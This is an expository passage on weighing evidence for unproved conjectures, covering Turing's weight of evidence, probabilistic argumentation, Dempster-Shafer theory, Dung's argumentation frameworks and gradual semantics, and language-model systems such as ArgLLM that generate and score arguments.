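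Proving a consequence of a conjecture supports the conjecture more if the consequence was doubtful. When A implies B, Bayes' rule reduces to P(A given B) = P(A)/P(B). Someone with credences of 0.5 in the conjecture and 0.95 in the consequence would raise their credence in the conjecture only to 0.53 on seeing the proof. With 0.6 in the consequence, they would raise it to 0.83, as in Corfield's example of the cone. This also explains another of Pólya's patterns, that a new consequence counts for more if it is very different from those already verified, because the earlier successes have done little to make it probable.

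### When weights of evidence add

Good's weight of evidence turns these multiplications into sums. The weight of E in favour of H is

log [P(E given H) / P(E given not H)],

and the log-odds of H after learning E are the log-odds before plus this weight. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, credits the idea to Alan Turing, who used it in wartime codebreaking in 1941. With logarithms to base 10, Turing called the unit a *ban*. A tenth of a ban, or *deciban*, multiplies the odds by about 5/4, and Good describes it as about the smallest weight that human judgment can perceive. In Corfield's example, a wrong formula for the area of a cut-off cone had a 0.2 chance of passing the friend's test, so passing carried a weight of 7 decibans.

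Turing also found that the expected factor in favour of a false hypothesis is 1. Suppose a die is fair, and the hypothesis is that someone has loaded it to give a six a third of the time. A six doubles the odds on the hypothesis, any other result multiplies them by 4/5, and 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 1. So the evidence has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of multiplying the odds on a false hypothesis by 1,024. The ten proofs that lowered a credence from 1/2 to 1/1025 could reduce the odds on a true sentence by that factor every time, because someone had selected them.

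When a second piece of evidence F arrives, we add the weight that F has for someone who already knows E. This equals the weight of F on its own if E and F are independent both given H and given not-H.

Suppose Corfield's formula must also give the area of a complete cone when the upper radius is zero, and that a wrong formula again has a 0.2 chance of passing. If the tests are independent for wrong formulas, the weights add up to 14 decibans, and even odds become 25:1. But half of all wrong formulas might contain a slip that makes them fail both tests, while the other half pass each test independently with probability 0.4. A wrong formula would still have a 0.2 chance of passing either test alone. However, one that has passed the first test can't contain the slip, so it has a 0.4 chance of passing the second. The second test is then worth only 4 decibans, and the odds after both tests are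 12.5:1.

Good observes that the condition usually requires H and not-H to be *simple* hypotheses, which fix the probability of every possible observation. "The formula is wrong" is not simple, because a formula can be wrong in many ways. The same is true of the negation of almost any conjecture.

Evidence is also hard to weigh when it is itself an argument from unproved lemmas. Weighing it requires knowing the probability that somebody would have come up with such an argument if the conclusion were false, which hardly anyone can estimate. It is easier to estimate how likely the lemmas are to be true.

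### Derivations that carry their premises

Krause, Ambler and colleagues (1995), in *A Logic of Argumentation for Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, present a logic, LA, that labels each proposition with the arguments supporting it. Fox, Krause and Elvang-Gøransson (2013), in *Argumentation as a General Framework for Uncertain Reasoning*, a paper that first appeared in 1993, describe an argument in LA as having three parts:

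- the sentence it supports;
- its *grounds*, which are the labels of all the axioms it uses;
- its *sign*, which says how much confidence it gives.

The signs can be symbols or numbers. The simplest useful set is "+" for some support and "++" for certainty. With these signs, one counts the arguments for a sentence, unless one of them is conclusive. In an example from Fox and colleagues, cells normally have limited growth (+), tumour cells are cells (++), and tumour cells do not have limited growth (++). For a particular tumour cell, these assumptions give one argument that its growth is limited and a conclusive argument that it is not.

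If the signs are numbers from 0 to 1, each step of a derivation multiplies the signs of the results it combines and pools their grounds. Fox and colleagues combine two separate arguments for the same sentence, with signs p and q, using Jacob Bernoulli's 1713 rule, p + q − pq. For example, two arguments that a patient has cancer, with signs of 0.7 and 0.5, have a combined sign of 0.85.

Now suppose a mathematician has proved a conjecture C from two unproved lemmas, a and b, and has also proved it from a and a third lemma, c. She treats the lemmas as independent and gives them credences of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. In LA she has two arguments for C:

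- one with grounds a and b, and sign 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56;
- one with grounds a and c, and sign 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.

(The axioms behind the two proofs are also among the grounds, but they have sign 1, so they don't affect the result.) Bernoulli's rule gives 0.56 + 0.40 − 0.224 = 0.736. This is too high because the rule assumes that the second argument has its usual chance of working when the first has failed, whereas both fail if a is false. At least one argument works exactly when a is true and at least one of b and c is true, which has probability 0.8 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.68.

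We can see the overlap from the grounds, because a appears in both sets, but Bernoulli's rule uses only the signs. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they treat their patient's symptoms as independent for the sake of the example, and they refer to a companion paper for arguments that depend on each other.

Ignoring an overlap can also make the total too low. In 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that the number of primes up to x sometimes exceeds a standard estimate, although it was below the estimate for every x anyone had checked. His proof has one case where the Riemann hypothesis is true and another where it is false. If someone has credence 0.9 in the hypothesis, the two arguments have signs of 0.9 and 0.1, and Bernoulli's rule combines them to give 0.91. But one of the cases must hold, so the theorem is certain. Multiplying signs at each step of a single derivation can also give too low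 a figure. If a has a sign of 0.8 and proves two statements that a later step joins, their conjunction gets 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. It should get at least 0.8, because it holds whenever a does.

A simpler rule, which avoids multiplication, gives each argument the credence of its least certain premise and gives the conclusion the highest credence among its arguments. In the example this gives 0.7, which is close to 0.68 only by luck. The rule would give 0.9 to an argument from 50 independent lemmas with credence 0.9 each, although the probability that all 50 are true is about 0.005.

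### Degree of support

Probabilistic argumentation, which Haenni, Kohlas and Lehmann presented under that name in 2000, avoids these errors by counting cases instead of combining finished arguments. Kohlas and Monney (2013), in *Probabilistic Assumption-Based Reasoning*, another paper from 1993, work out the mathematics for assumptions that are independent and have known probabilities. If no contradictions arise, the method is as follows:

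1. List every *scenario*, meaning every way of labelling the assumptions true or false. Find the probability of each by multiplication.
2. Check whether each scenario, together with what one already knows, proves C.
3. Add up the probabilities of the scenarios that do. The total is the *degree of support* for C.

Three lemmas give eight scenarios, and C follows in three of them. All three lemmas are true with probability 0.28, only a and b with probability 0.28, and only a and c with 0.12. These add up to 0.68. There is no need to check whether the arguments share premises, because each scenario is counted once, however many arguments work in it. Littlewood's theorem gets probability 1 for the same reason.

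The degree of support for C is the probability that the true assumptions prove C, which is not the same as the probability that C is true. C could be true for reasons unrelated to these lemmas, so the remaining 0.32 is not evidence against C.

Suppose the mathematician then finds a fourth lemma, d, that proves not-C. She gives it a credence of 0.2, independently of the others. *Probabilistic Argumentation and Information Algebras of Probability Potentials* (2018) describes the general procedure for joining two such bodies of argument, which is to pair each scenario of one with each scenario of the other and keep the consistent pairs. Here there are four kinds of case:

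| | d is true | d is false |
|---|---|---|
| **a is true, and b or c is true** | 0.136 (contradictory) | 0.544 (proves C) |
| **Otherwise** | 0.064 (proves not-C) | 0.256 (proves neither) |

The cases in the first cell would prove both C and not-C, so they cannot occur. Conditioning removes them and divides the probabilities of the remaining cases by 0.864. The degree of support is then about 0.63 for C and 0.07 for not-C, with 0.30 undecided.

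Haenni, Romeijn and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Logics and Probabilistic Networks*, write the general formula as

support for C = [P(scenarios that prove C) − P(contradictory scenarios)] / [1 − P(contradictory scenarios)].

The first term includes the contradictory scenarios because a contradiction proves every statement, including C. Haenni and colleagues also define the *degree of possibility* of C as 1 minus the support for not-C. Here it is about 0.93, and one can read 0.63 and 0.93 as lower and upper bounds on the probability of C.

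In LA, by contrast, arguments for a sentence and arguments against it do not affect each other. C would keep its 0.736 and not-C would get 0.2. Fox and colleagues call this a defect. They suggest adding up each side separately and comparing the totals, and they also let some arguments defeat others.

Removing contradictory cases also changes the mathematician's credences in her lemmas, because she has learned that the lemmas cannot all be true. Her credence in d falls from 0.2 to 0.07 and her credence in a falls from 0.8 to 0.77. The two lemmas are also no longer independent.

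It also exposes her to the manipulation that Demski described. Suppose she gives credence 1/2 to a refutable lemma e and treats it as independent of a. A proof that a and e are not both true then lowers her credence in a from 0.8 to 0.67.

### Belief functions

The figures 0.63, 0.07 and 0.30 also form a *belief function* in Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster began in 1967 and Glenn Shafer developed in a 1976 book. As *A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions* (2013) explains, a body of evidence in this theory distributes a total of 1 over sets of hypotheses instead of single hypotheses. In the example, 0.63 goes to the set containing only C, 0.07 to the set containing only not-C, and 0.30 to the set containing both. The *belief* in a hypothesis is the total assigned to sets that guarantee it, and its *plausibility* is the total assigned to sets that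 leave it possible. Belief and plausibility match the degrees of support and possibility, respectively.

Dempster's rule combines two independent bodies of evidence. If one means "H₁ or H₂" and the other means "H₂ or H₃", together they mean H₂, and the probability of that combination is the product of their two probabilities. The rule then drops the contradictory combinations and rescales the remaining probabilities. It reproduces the table when applied to the arguments from a, b and c on one side and the argument from d on the other.

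However, Dempster's rule gives 0.736 again if we treat the argument from a and b and the argument from a and c as separate bodies of evidence. The rule requires independent evidence, and these arguments share the premise a. Haenni and colleagues point out that one can translate any probabilistic argumentation system into a belief function, and any belief function into such a system. Dempster's rule is central to Dempster–Shafer theory but has almost no role in probabilistic argumentation, where one combines the underlying sentences and assumptions and so keeps track of which premises the arguments share.

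Degrees of support can be very misleading if the assumptions leave out relevant information. Kohlas and Monney give the example of a burglar alarm going off. The probability that something other than a burglar, such as an earthquake, would set it off is 0.01. If there is no such cause, there must be a burglar, so the degree of support for a burglary is 0.99. But this calculation leaves out how common burglaries are. If the chance of one that night was 1 in 10,000, then by Bayes' rule the probability of a burglary is about 1%.

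The same thing can happen in arithmetic. An odd number near 10¹⁰⁰ has about a 1 in 115 chance of being prime. Suppose one such number passes a test that every prime passes but that 1% of composite numbers also pass. The assumption that the number would fail the test if it were composite has probability 0.99. Together with the test result, this assumption proves that the number is prime, so the degree of support is 0.99. But passing the test multiplies the prior odds of 1:114 by 100, which gives a probability of only about 47% that the number is prime.

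To correct this, we add the assumption that the number is prime, with probability 1 in 115. The scenarios in which the number is composite and the test exposes composites then contradict the test result, and removing them leaves a 47% degree of support for the number being prime. Haenni and colleagues note that when every variable has a probability, the degree of support is the ordinary conditional probability. A degree of support may therefore be low only because nobody has found an argument, or high because somebody has left out the base rate.

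### Working with the arguments found so far

Suppose the mathematician does not yet know all the arguments. After finding the one from a and b, she knows that the support for C is at least 0.56. After finding the one from a and c, she can raise this bound to 0.68. If no scenario is contradictory, a new argument for C can only add to the scenarios that prove it, so she has a valid lower bound whenever she stops.

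This guarantee fails when assumptions can contradict each other. The argument from d lowered the support for C from 0.68 to 0.63, and the fall can be much larger. If a and b contradicted each other, scenarios with a total probability of 0.56 would be ruled out, leaving 0.44. C could then be proved only in the scenarios where a and c are true and b is false, which have probability 0.12, so its support would fall to 0.12/0.44, or about 0.27.

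Even with a complete list of arguments, the exact figure can be hard to compute, because each further assumption doubles the number of scenarios. Kohlas and Monney therefore work with *minimal* arguments, which no longer prove the conclusion if any assumption is removed. One method adds the probabilities of the arguments, subtracts the overlap of each pair, adds back the overlap of each triple, and so on. In the example this gives 0.56 + 0.40 − 0.28 = 0.68. With 20 arguments the full sum has more than a million terms, but stopping after a round of additions gives an upper bound, and stopping after a round of subtractions gives a lower bound.

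Another method splits the cases into mutually exclusive ones. For C, these are "a and b", with probability 0.56, and "a and c but not b", with probability 0.12. This often needs fewer terms when there are many arguments. But all the methods that Kohlas and Monney discuss can take exponential time, and the problem is NP-hard. Engineers face the same problem when they calculate the probability that a network with unreliable links stays connected. Each working route in the network corresponds to an argument.

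An approximate answer often takes less computation. One can repeatedly draw truth values for the lemmas at random and record how often at least one known argument works. With ten thousand draws, the estimate would usually be within one percentage point of 0.68. This method fails if nearly all scenarios are contradictory, because one then has to discard nearly every draw.

### Unproved lemmas as assumptions

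Kohlas and Monney had in mind assumptions that logic does not settle, such as whether an alarm works, but PA can prove or refute a lemma. If PA settles a, b and c, seven of the eight scenarios contradict PA. A reasoner who removed all seven would know which lemmas are true, and the exact support for C would be 0 or 1. If PA proves C directly, C follows in every scenario, and its support is 1 whatever the credences in the lemmas. Computing the exact degree of support therefore requires logical omniscience.

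The mathematician gets 0.68 only if she removes the contradictions she has found and no others. The figure is then a summary of her present arguments and depends entirely on the credences she started with. It is no longer a lower bound on the exact support, because that support is 0 if C is false.

Haenni and colleagues do not tie these starting probabilities to any particular interpretation of probability. Some lemmas have relevant frequencies, such as the fraction of numbers near N that are prime, which is about 1/ln N. Others come from a source with a track record, such as a computer calculation or a long proof that few people have checked. For these, Haenni and colleagues add an assumption that the source is reliable and treat its claim as following from that assumption.

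In one example, a source with reliability 0.7 reports x, a second with reliability 0.9 reports that x implies y, and a third with reliability 0.3 reports that z is true exactly when y is false. No combination of reliable sources proves z, so its support is 0. If all three sources are reliable, z is false, so its degree of possibility is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 0.81. This assumes that an unreliable source's report carries no information. If unreliable sources instead knew the truth and always stated the opposite, their reports would be informative too.

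The credence in a lemma may also come from arguments based on other lemmas. One can include those arguments in the calculation, but the chain has to end in a frequency, a track record or a judgment. If that judgment is poor, the calculation cannot correct it.

Independence is also an assumption, and a doubtful one for lemmas from the same area of mathematics. If b implies a, for example, the argument from a and b holds with probability 0.7 instead of 0.56. If we assume nothing about how the lemmas are related, the probability that at least one argument for C works could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8, given the three credences. Treating the lemmas as independent is a reasonable default until we find an argument that connects them.

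### Grades instead of probabilities

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *Strength Factors*, propose a system for cases where some sentences have no meaningful probability. They take five grades of belief from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm: acceptable (1), some presumption in favour (2), beyond reasonable doubt (3), evident (4) and certain (5). The grades depend on how reasonable beliefs are relative to one another. For instance, a belief has grade 2 if it is more reasonable than believing the opposite, and grade 3 if it is more reasonable than withholding judgment.

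Chisholm left "more reasonable" undefined. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord define it for two sentences as follows:

1. If both have probabilities, the more probable one is more reasonable.
2. If at least one has no probability but both have proofs, the one with the cheaper proof is more reasonable. The cost might be the length of the proof or the time needed to find it.
3. If at least one has no probability and at least one has no proof, compare how much one would have to change the background axioms to prove each sentence without creating a contradiction. The one that needs the smaller change is more reasonable.

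A murder case illustrates the third rule. The killer owned the gun, and either Alice or Bob is guilty. Alice owned the gun earlier. To prove that she did it, a detective only has to add that she still owned it. To prove that Bob did it, he has to add some event that passed the gun to Bob, which is a more complicated change. So there is some presumption that Alice is guilty.

This works less well for an open conjecture. Adding a sentence as an axiom always gives a proof of it, and the same is true of its negation. If the size of a change depends on the length of the added axioms, a sentence may seem more reasonable than its negation just because it is one symbol shorter, as in Demski's random theories. The third rule also requires checking that the changed axioms are consistent, which no program can do in general.

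Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use a weakest-link rule, which gives a conclusion the lowest grade among its premises. If a, b and c all have grade 3, the first argument for C gives it grade 3, and adding the second does not change that. The rule also requires the premises' grades to differ by at most 2, so if PA's axioms are certain, the reasoner cannot combine them with a lemma that has only some presumption in its favour.

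The limit on the difference is meant to handle the lottery paradox. In a lottery with a trillion tickets and one winner, it seems reasonable to believe that any given ticket will lose, but absurd to conclude that all of them will. Under these rules, the belief that some ticket wins has grade 5, and the belief that a given ticket loses has grade 2. The weakest-link rule then gives grade 2 to "no ticket wins". Govindarajulu and Bringsjord accept both conclusions and rely on the three-grade difference to stop the agent from combining them.

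But their own conditions rule this out. They prove that a belief with a higher grade also has every lower grade, so "some ticket wins" has grade 2 as well as grade 5. By the definition of grade 2, believing that some ticket wins and believing that none does are then each more reasonable than the other. The weakest-link rule causes this contradiction because it does not lower the grade when an argument combines a trillion slightly uncertain premises.

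## Networks of arguments that attack and support one another

Fox and colleagues extended a theory about support by letting some arguments defeat others. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung built a theory entirely on defeat. Each of his *argumentation frameworks* consists of a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. The arguments have no inner structure and no probabilities. A reasoner uses the framework only to determine which arguments can be accepted together.

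Argument a is the calculation which suggests that there are no more Fermat primes. Argument b attacks a on the grounds that Fermat numbers have no small divisors, so the calculation underestimates their chance of being prime. Argument c attacks b on the grounds that mathematicians have already shown the Fermat numbers for n = 5 to 32 to be composite, and the rest are so large that the correction hardly matters.

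Bistarelli and Santini (2012) set out Dung's definitions in *ConArg*. A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks itself or another member. A set *defends* an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is *admissible*. In the example, {a, c} is admissible, but {a} is not, because b attacks a and a does not attack b.

Dung offered several standards for choosing among such sets, including these:

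- To find the *grounded extension*, accept every argument that has no attackers, then every argument that the accepted ones defend, and so on until nothing changes.
- A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains.
- A *stable extension* is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

Here they all select {a, c}, but they can disagree when attacks form a cycle. If two arguments attack each other, each forms a preferred and stable extension by itself, but the grounded extension is empty. If three arguments attack one another in a circle, no stable extension exists and the only preferred extension is empty.

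New arguments can reverse these verdicts. If somebody finds an argument d that attacks c, the grounded extension changes from {a, c} to {b, d}.

### Tolerating some inconsistency

In Dung's framework, an attack either succeeds or fails. In 2011, Paul Dunne and colleagues gave each attack a positive weight and let the reasoner ignore any set of attacks whose total weight is at most β, the *inconsistency budget*.

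Suppose c's attack on b has weight 1 and b's attack on a has weight 3. With a budget of 0, the grounded extension is {a, c}. With a budget of 1, the reasoner can also ignore c's attack, which makes {b, c} another grounded extension. With a budget of 4, the reasoner can ignore both attacks and accept all three arguments.

The number of possible answers can grow quickly as the budget increases. Bistarelli and Santini report that deciding whether an argument belongs to at least one of the resulting grounded extensions is NP-complete, although Dung's original grounded extension is easy to compute. It is also hard to check whether a given budget is the smallest that admits a given set of arguments.

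A budget measures how much conflict the reasoner will tolerate. It does not give the chance that an objection is wrong, which a mathematician would want to know before ignoring it.

### Strengths instead of verdicts

Another approach gives each argument an initial weight from 0 to 1 and lets its attackers reduce it. A rule for working out the resulting strengths is called a *gradual semantics*. Libman, Oren and Yun (2024), in *Abstract Weighted Based Gradual Semantics in Argumentation Theory*, describe three rules that Leila Amgoud and colleagues studied in 2017. One of them is the weighted *h-categorizer*:

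strength = initial weight / (1 + sum of the attackers' strengths).

If a, b and c have initial weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the strength of c stays at 0.5 because nothing attacks it. The strength of b is 0.6/1.5 = 0.4, and the strength of a is 0.9/1.4, or about 0.64.

Now a new argument d appears, with an initial weight of 0.8. Its effect on a depends on what it attacks:

- If d attacks a, the strength of a falls to 0.9/(1 + 0.4 + 0.8), or about 0.41.
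- If d attacks b, the strength of b falls to 0.26 and that of a rises to 0.71.
- If d attacks c, the strength of c falls to 0.28, that of b rises to 0.47, and that of a falls to 0.61.

In the last case, Dung's grounded extension drops a altogether, while the h-categorizer lowers its strength by only 0.03.

Of the other two rules, the *max-based* rule divides the initial weight by 1 plus the strength of the strongest attacker. The *card-based* rule divides it by the sum of 1, the number of attackers with an initial weight above 0, and the average strength of those attackers. Suppose an argument with initial weight 0.9 has ten attackers of strength 0.1 each. Its strength is 0.82 under the max-based rule, 0.45 under the h-categorizer and 0.08 under the card-based rule.

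These differences can change how the arguments rank. Libman and colleagues discuss an example with four arguments. The one with the highest initial weight, 0.92, ranks first under the max-based rule, second under the h-categorizer and last under the card-based rule.

### Cycles

When arguments attack each other in a cycle, each one's strength depends on the others, so none can be calculated first. The three rules instead start with the initial weights and repeatedly recalculate all the strengths. Under the h-categorizer, if two arguments of weight 1 attack each other, their strengths go from 1 to 1/2, then 2/3, 3/5 and 5/8, and eventually settle at about 0.618.

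This works because attackers can only lower a strength, so the initial weights are upper limits on the final strengths. Using the attackers' upper limits in the formula gives lower limits for their targets, and using those lower limits gives tighter upper limits. The two series of limits converge to the same values. Amgoud and colleagues proved that all three rules converge to a single solution in any finite network, and Libman and colleagues extended the result to a large family of rules.

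Other rules can fail to converge. Suppose an argument's strength is its initial weight times (1 minus the strength of its only attacker). If two arguments of weight 1 attack each other, both strengths go from 1 to 0, back to 1, and so on forever. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) allows for this by letting a final strength be "undefined".

A common remedy is to move each strength towards the value the rule gives, at a speed proportional to the remaining gap. In the example, both strengths then fall smoothly from 1 and settle at 1/2.

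### Principles for choosing a rule

Researchers compare rules by the principles they satisfy. Some principles are hard to dispute. For example, *anonymity* requires that an argument's strength not depend on its name, and *independence* requires that it not depend on arguments in a separate part of the network.

Some requirements reflect a choice about whether the strength or the number of attackers matters more. One could require that a single strong attacker weaken an argument more than any number of weaker ones, as under the max-based rule, or that more attackers always weaken it more than fewer, as under the card-based rule. No rule can satisfy both requirements. The h-categorizer satisfies neither, because it lets several weak attackers have the same effect as one strong attacker.

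Under the h-categorizer, an argument with a positive initial weight always keeps some strength, however strong its attackers are. This property, called *resilience*, suits a political debate but can be wrong for mathematics. Suppose c is a proof that b, an objection to a, contains a mistake, so c has weight 1. The strength of b falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and the strength of a becomes 0.9/1.3, or about 0.69. But b is wrong, so a should return to its initial weight of 0.9.

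The card-based rule has a different problem. Any attacker with a positive weight, even 0.001, cuts its target's strength by at least half.

### Support as well as attack

Mathematical arguments often support each other, which Dung's frameworks cannot express directly. A *quantitative bipolar argumentation framework* has arrows for both attack and support, and gives each argument an initial weight, usually called its *base score*. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, use a rule for these frameworks called DF-QuAD, which works as follows:

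1. Combine the strengths v₁, v₂, … of an argument's attackers into A = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…, with A = 0 if there are none.
2. Combine its supporters in the same way into S.
3. If S is at least A, raise the base score w to w + (1 − w)(S − A). Otherwise lower it to w − w(A − S).

For example, a claim with a base score of 0.5, one supporter of strength 0.85 and one attacker of strength 0.7 has a final strength of 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.7) = 0.575.

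The first two steps use Bernoulli's rule, so DF-QuAD counts shared premises twice. If the conjecture C has a base score of 0 and is supported by the two arguments that share the lemma a, DF-QuAD gives it a strength of 0.736, the same overestimate as before.

Another rule, *quadratic energy*, subtracts the sum of the attackers' strengths from the sum of the supporters' strengths to get E, and replaces the difference in step 3 with E²/(1 + E²). This greatly reduces the effect of small differences. In the example, E is 0.15 and the claim ends up at only 0.511. Researchers are still proposing new rules, such as the one in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (2026).

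*Abstract dialectical frameworks* are more flexible, because each statement has its own *acceptance condition*, a formula for how its status depends on other statements. For C, the condition could be "a, and either b or c", where a, b and c are the three lemmas, so the shared lemma a appears only once. *Weighted Abstract Dialectical Frameworks* (Brewka, Pührer and colleagues, 2018) extends this to values other than true and false, including all the numbers from 0 to 1. The user has to decide how to calculate with these values. If "and" takes the smaller value and "or" the larger, values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 for a, b and c give C a value of 0.7, as the weakest-link rule did.

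To find the grounded values, one starts with every statement undefined. A statement gets a value if its condition gives the same result whatever values the undefined statements take, and one repeats this step until nothing changes. If the condition for C is "1 minus the value of not-C" and the condition for not-C is "1 minus the value of C", both stay undefined. Any two values that add up to 1 would satisfy these conditions, and the framework gives no reason to prefer one pair over another.

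### What the strengths mean

The same two arguments can get very different strengths. Suppose an argument for C has initial weight 0.68, an argument for not-C has initial weight 0.2, and they attack each other. (These were the figures for C and not-C in the example of the four lemmas, before the mathematician allowed for the conflict.) The rules give:

| Rule | Argument for C | Argument for not-C | Sum |
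|---|---|---|---|
| h-categorizer or max-based | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| Card-based | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| DF-QuAD | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |

None of the sums is 1, so we cannot read the strengths as credences in C and not-C. The sum can even exceed 1, since the h-categorizer gives each argument a strength of 0.62 when both have weight 1.

The DF-QuAD figures equal the degrees of support after conditioning because both calculations lead to the same formula. If two arguments with initial weights u and v attack each other, solving DF-QuAD's equations gives the first a strength of u(1 − v)/(1 − uv). This is the probability that the first argument works and the second doesn't, given that they don't both work. So in this small network the remaining 0.30 is again the probability that neither argument works. The other rules in the table have no such interpretation.

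Beginning with probabilities is a more direct way to make sense of the numbers. *SMProbLog* (Totis, De Raedt and Kimmig, 2023) describes two approaches that Anthony Hunter distinguished in 2013.

In the *constellations* approach, we are uncertain which arguments belong in the network. We give each possible network a probability, and to find the probability of accepting an argument, we add up the probabilities of the networks in which it is acceptable under Dung's theory. Suppose a, b and c are present independently with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. We accept a if it is present, unless b is present and c is not, so the probability of accepting a is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.63.

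DF-QuAD gives the same figure, and does so whenever all the arrows are attacks and the network is a tree, so that each argument has only one route to the main claim. In such a network, we accept an argument if it is present and we accept none of its attackers. The branches are independent, so we can multiply the probabilities, as DF-QuAD does. The h-categorizer's 0.64 is close only by coincidence. With ten independent attackers of strength 0.1, the probability of accepting an argument of weight 0.9 is 0.31, but the h-categorizer gives it 0.45.

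The match can fail when arguments attack one another in a cycle. For the arguments about C and not-C, the constellations approach with grounded extensions gives probabilities of 0.54 and 0.06. It leaves C undecided in the case where both arguments are present, whereas conditioning excludes that case.

In the *epistemic* approach, the probability of an argument is a person's credence in it, and the attacks limit which credences are reasonable. Typically, the credences in an argument and its attacker must add up to at most 1. Credences of 0.9 in a and 0.6 in b would break this rule, but 0.3 in both would satisfy it. The rule therefore usually leaves a range of permissible credences.

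Totis and colleagues start with the credences and treat the attacks as logical rules, which gives a joint probability distribution over the arguments. One can then calculate how much accepting one argument should change the credence in another.

### Where the initial weights come from

All these calculations need initial weights. In *Intrinsic Argument Strength in Structured Argumentation*, Spaans (2021) proposes deriving them from the weights of an argument's premises and inference rules. Axioms and strict rules, which have no exceptions, get weight 1, so a proof from the axioms also gets weight 1. A defeasible rule, such as "if it is a bird, it can fly", gets less, perhaps 0.95. Someone still has to choose that number, as with the credences in lemmas.

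Libman and colleagues prove that for a broad class of rules, including the h-categorizer, suitable initial weights can produce any ranking of the arguments in any network. For example, initial weights of 0.26, 0.33 and 0.1 for a, b and c make b the strongest, although c attacks it. The network alone therefore gives no information about which argument will be strongest. I think this is the main weakness of using gradual semantics to set credences. The networks show how changing one weight affects the rest, but they provide no check on the weights themselves.

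Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel (2021), in *An Awareness Epistemic Framework for Belief, Argumentation and Their Dynamics*, also point out a danger of circularity, since an argument is better if we believe its premises, but we should believe what good arguments support. They avoid this with basic beliefs that do not rest on arguments. In their logic, a reasoner can use only the arguments it is aware of, so someone who believes PA's axioms does not explicitly believe a theorem until they are aware of a proof. But the theory also includes an idealized version of the reasoner's basic beliefs that contains all their logical consequences, so that part still assumes logical omniscience.

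### Language models that generate arguments

Freedman and colleagues use language models, programs trained to produce text, to write the arguments and choose the initial weights. Their system, ArgLLM, checks a claim as follows:

1. The model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it also writes an argument for and an argument against each of those, which makes seven nodes including the claim.
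2. The model gives each argument a score from 0 to 100%, which becomes its base score. The claim itself starts either at 0.5 or at a score that the model gives it.
3. DF-QuAD calculates the claim's final strength, and the system answers "true" if this is above 0.5.

In one example, the claim is that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument scores 0.85, the opposing one scores 0.7, and the claim's final strength is 0.75. If the claim had started at a neutral 0.5, those scores would have raised it only to 0.575, so it must have started at about 0.71. The model's initial guess therefore accounts for more of the final strength above 0.5 than the arguments do.

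The accuracy figures also suggest that the starting score matters. Freedman and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of 500 claims, about common misconceptions, multi-step reasoning and medicine. They also tested GPT-4o, but only on the medical claims. Asking GPT-4o whether each claim was true gave 85% accuracy. ArgLLM with one layer of arguments reached 83% when the model chose the starting score and 74% when the score was fixed at 0.5. Over all 22 combinations of model and dataset, the best version of ArgLLM beat the best of three simpler methods in only six.

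Freedman and colleagues put more weight on another advantage, that people can inspect and correct the reasoning. In one case, the system wrongly called a claim false because of an opposing argument with a score of 0.9. Lowering this score to 0.5, because the argument was fallacious, changed the answer to true. Freedman and colleagues also prove that under DF-QuAD, raising the score of an argument that favours the claim never lowers the claim's strength, and raising the score of an argument against the claim never increases that strength. An argument that attacks an attacker counts as favouring the claim.

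The explanation is faithful in the sense that the final answer follows from the displayed arguments and scores, but it does not show why the model assigned those scores.

Later systems change different steps. *MArgE* (2025) combines arguments from several language models. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) trains models to generate arguments, using rewards that depend on the strengths DF-QuAD calculates. It also adds "uncertain" as a third answer.

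Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, tested ArgLLM on 2,186 questions about real debates, such as which side won or whether the US Supreme Court ruled for the petitioner. ArgLLM answered about 65% correctly, while the same language model answered 74% correctly when asked directly. But they used the version in which the claim starts at 0.5, which was generally the weaker one in the earlier tests.

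Their own system, Qnt-Arg, reached 78.4% accuracy. It writes arguments from each speaker's point of view, scores an argument's quality separately from its relevance to its target, and takes the starting score from a second model that specializes in decisions. That second model alone scored 77.0%, so the arguments added only 1.4 points. With a neutral starting score, accuracy fell to 74.8%.

The arguments helped most when the second model was unsure. In a debate about allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport, it gave the "for" side a 0.385 chance of winning. The network raised this to 0.526, and the "for" side did win. Without two replies to opposing arguments, the figure would have been 0.492. But when the second model was at least 80% confident, adding the arguments corrected 25 mistakes and introduced 33.

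Han and colleagues also gave a language model the whole network and asked it to decide. It was right 75.1% of the time, three percentage points below the fixed formula. This suggests some value in doing the final calculation with an explicit rule. But the questions were mostly about who persuaded whom, so the results provide little evidence about judging whether a mathematical sentence is true.

### From disputes to theorems

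These frameworks were mostly built for disputes, not for unproved theorems. In a typical application, *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) uses DF-QuAD to represent politicians' arguments. *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice* (2020) reports Erik Krabbe's view that proving something begins as an inquiry, with mathematicians working together on a question none of them has prejudged.

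Mathematicians attack each other's arguments. In *Proofs and Refutations*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos described this process for Euler's formula, according to which corners minus edges plus faces equals 2 for any solid with flat faces. A cube satisfies the formula, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hole inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Defenders of the formula can deny that the hollow cube is a proper polyhedron, which Lakatos called *monster-barring*, or restrict the formula to solids without such holes.

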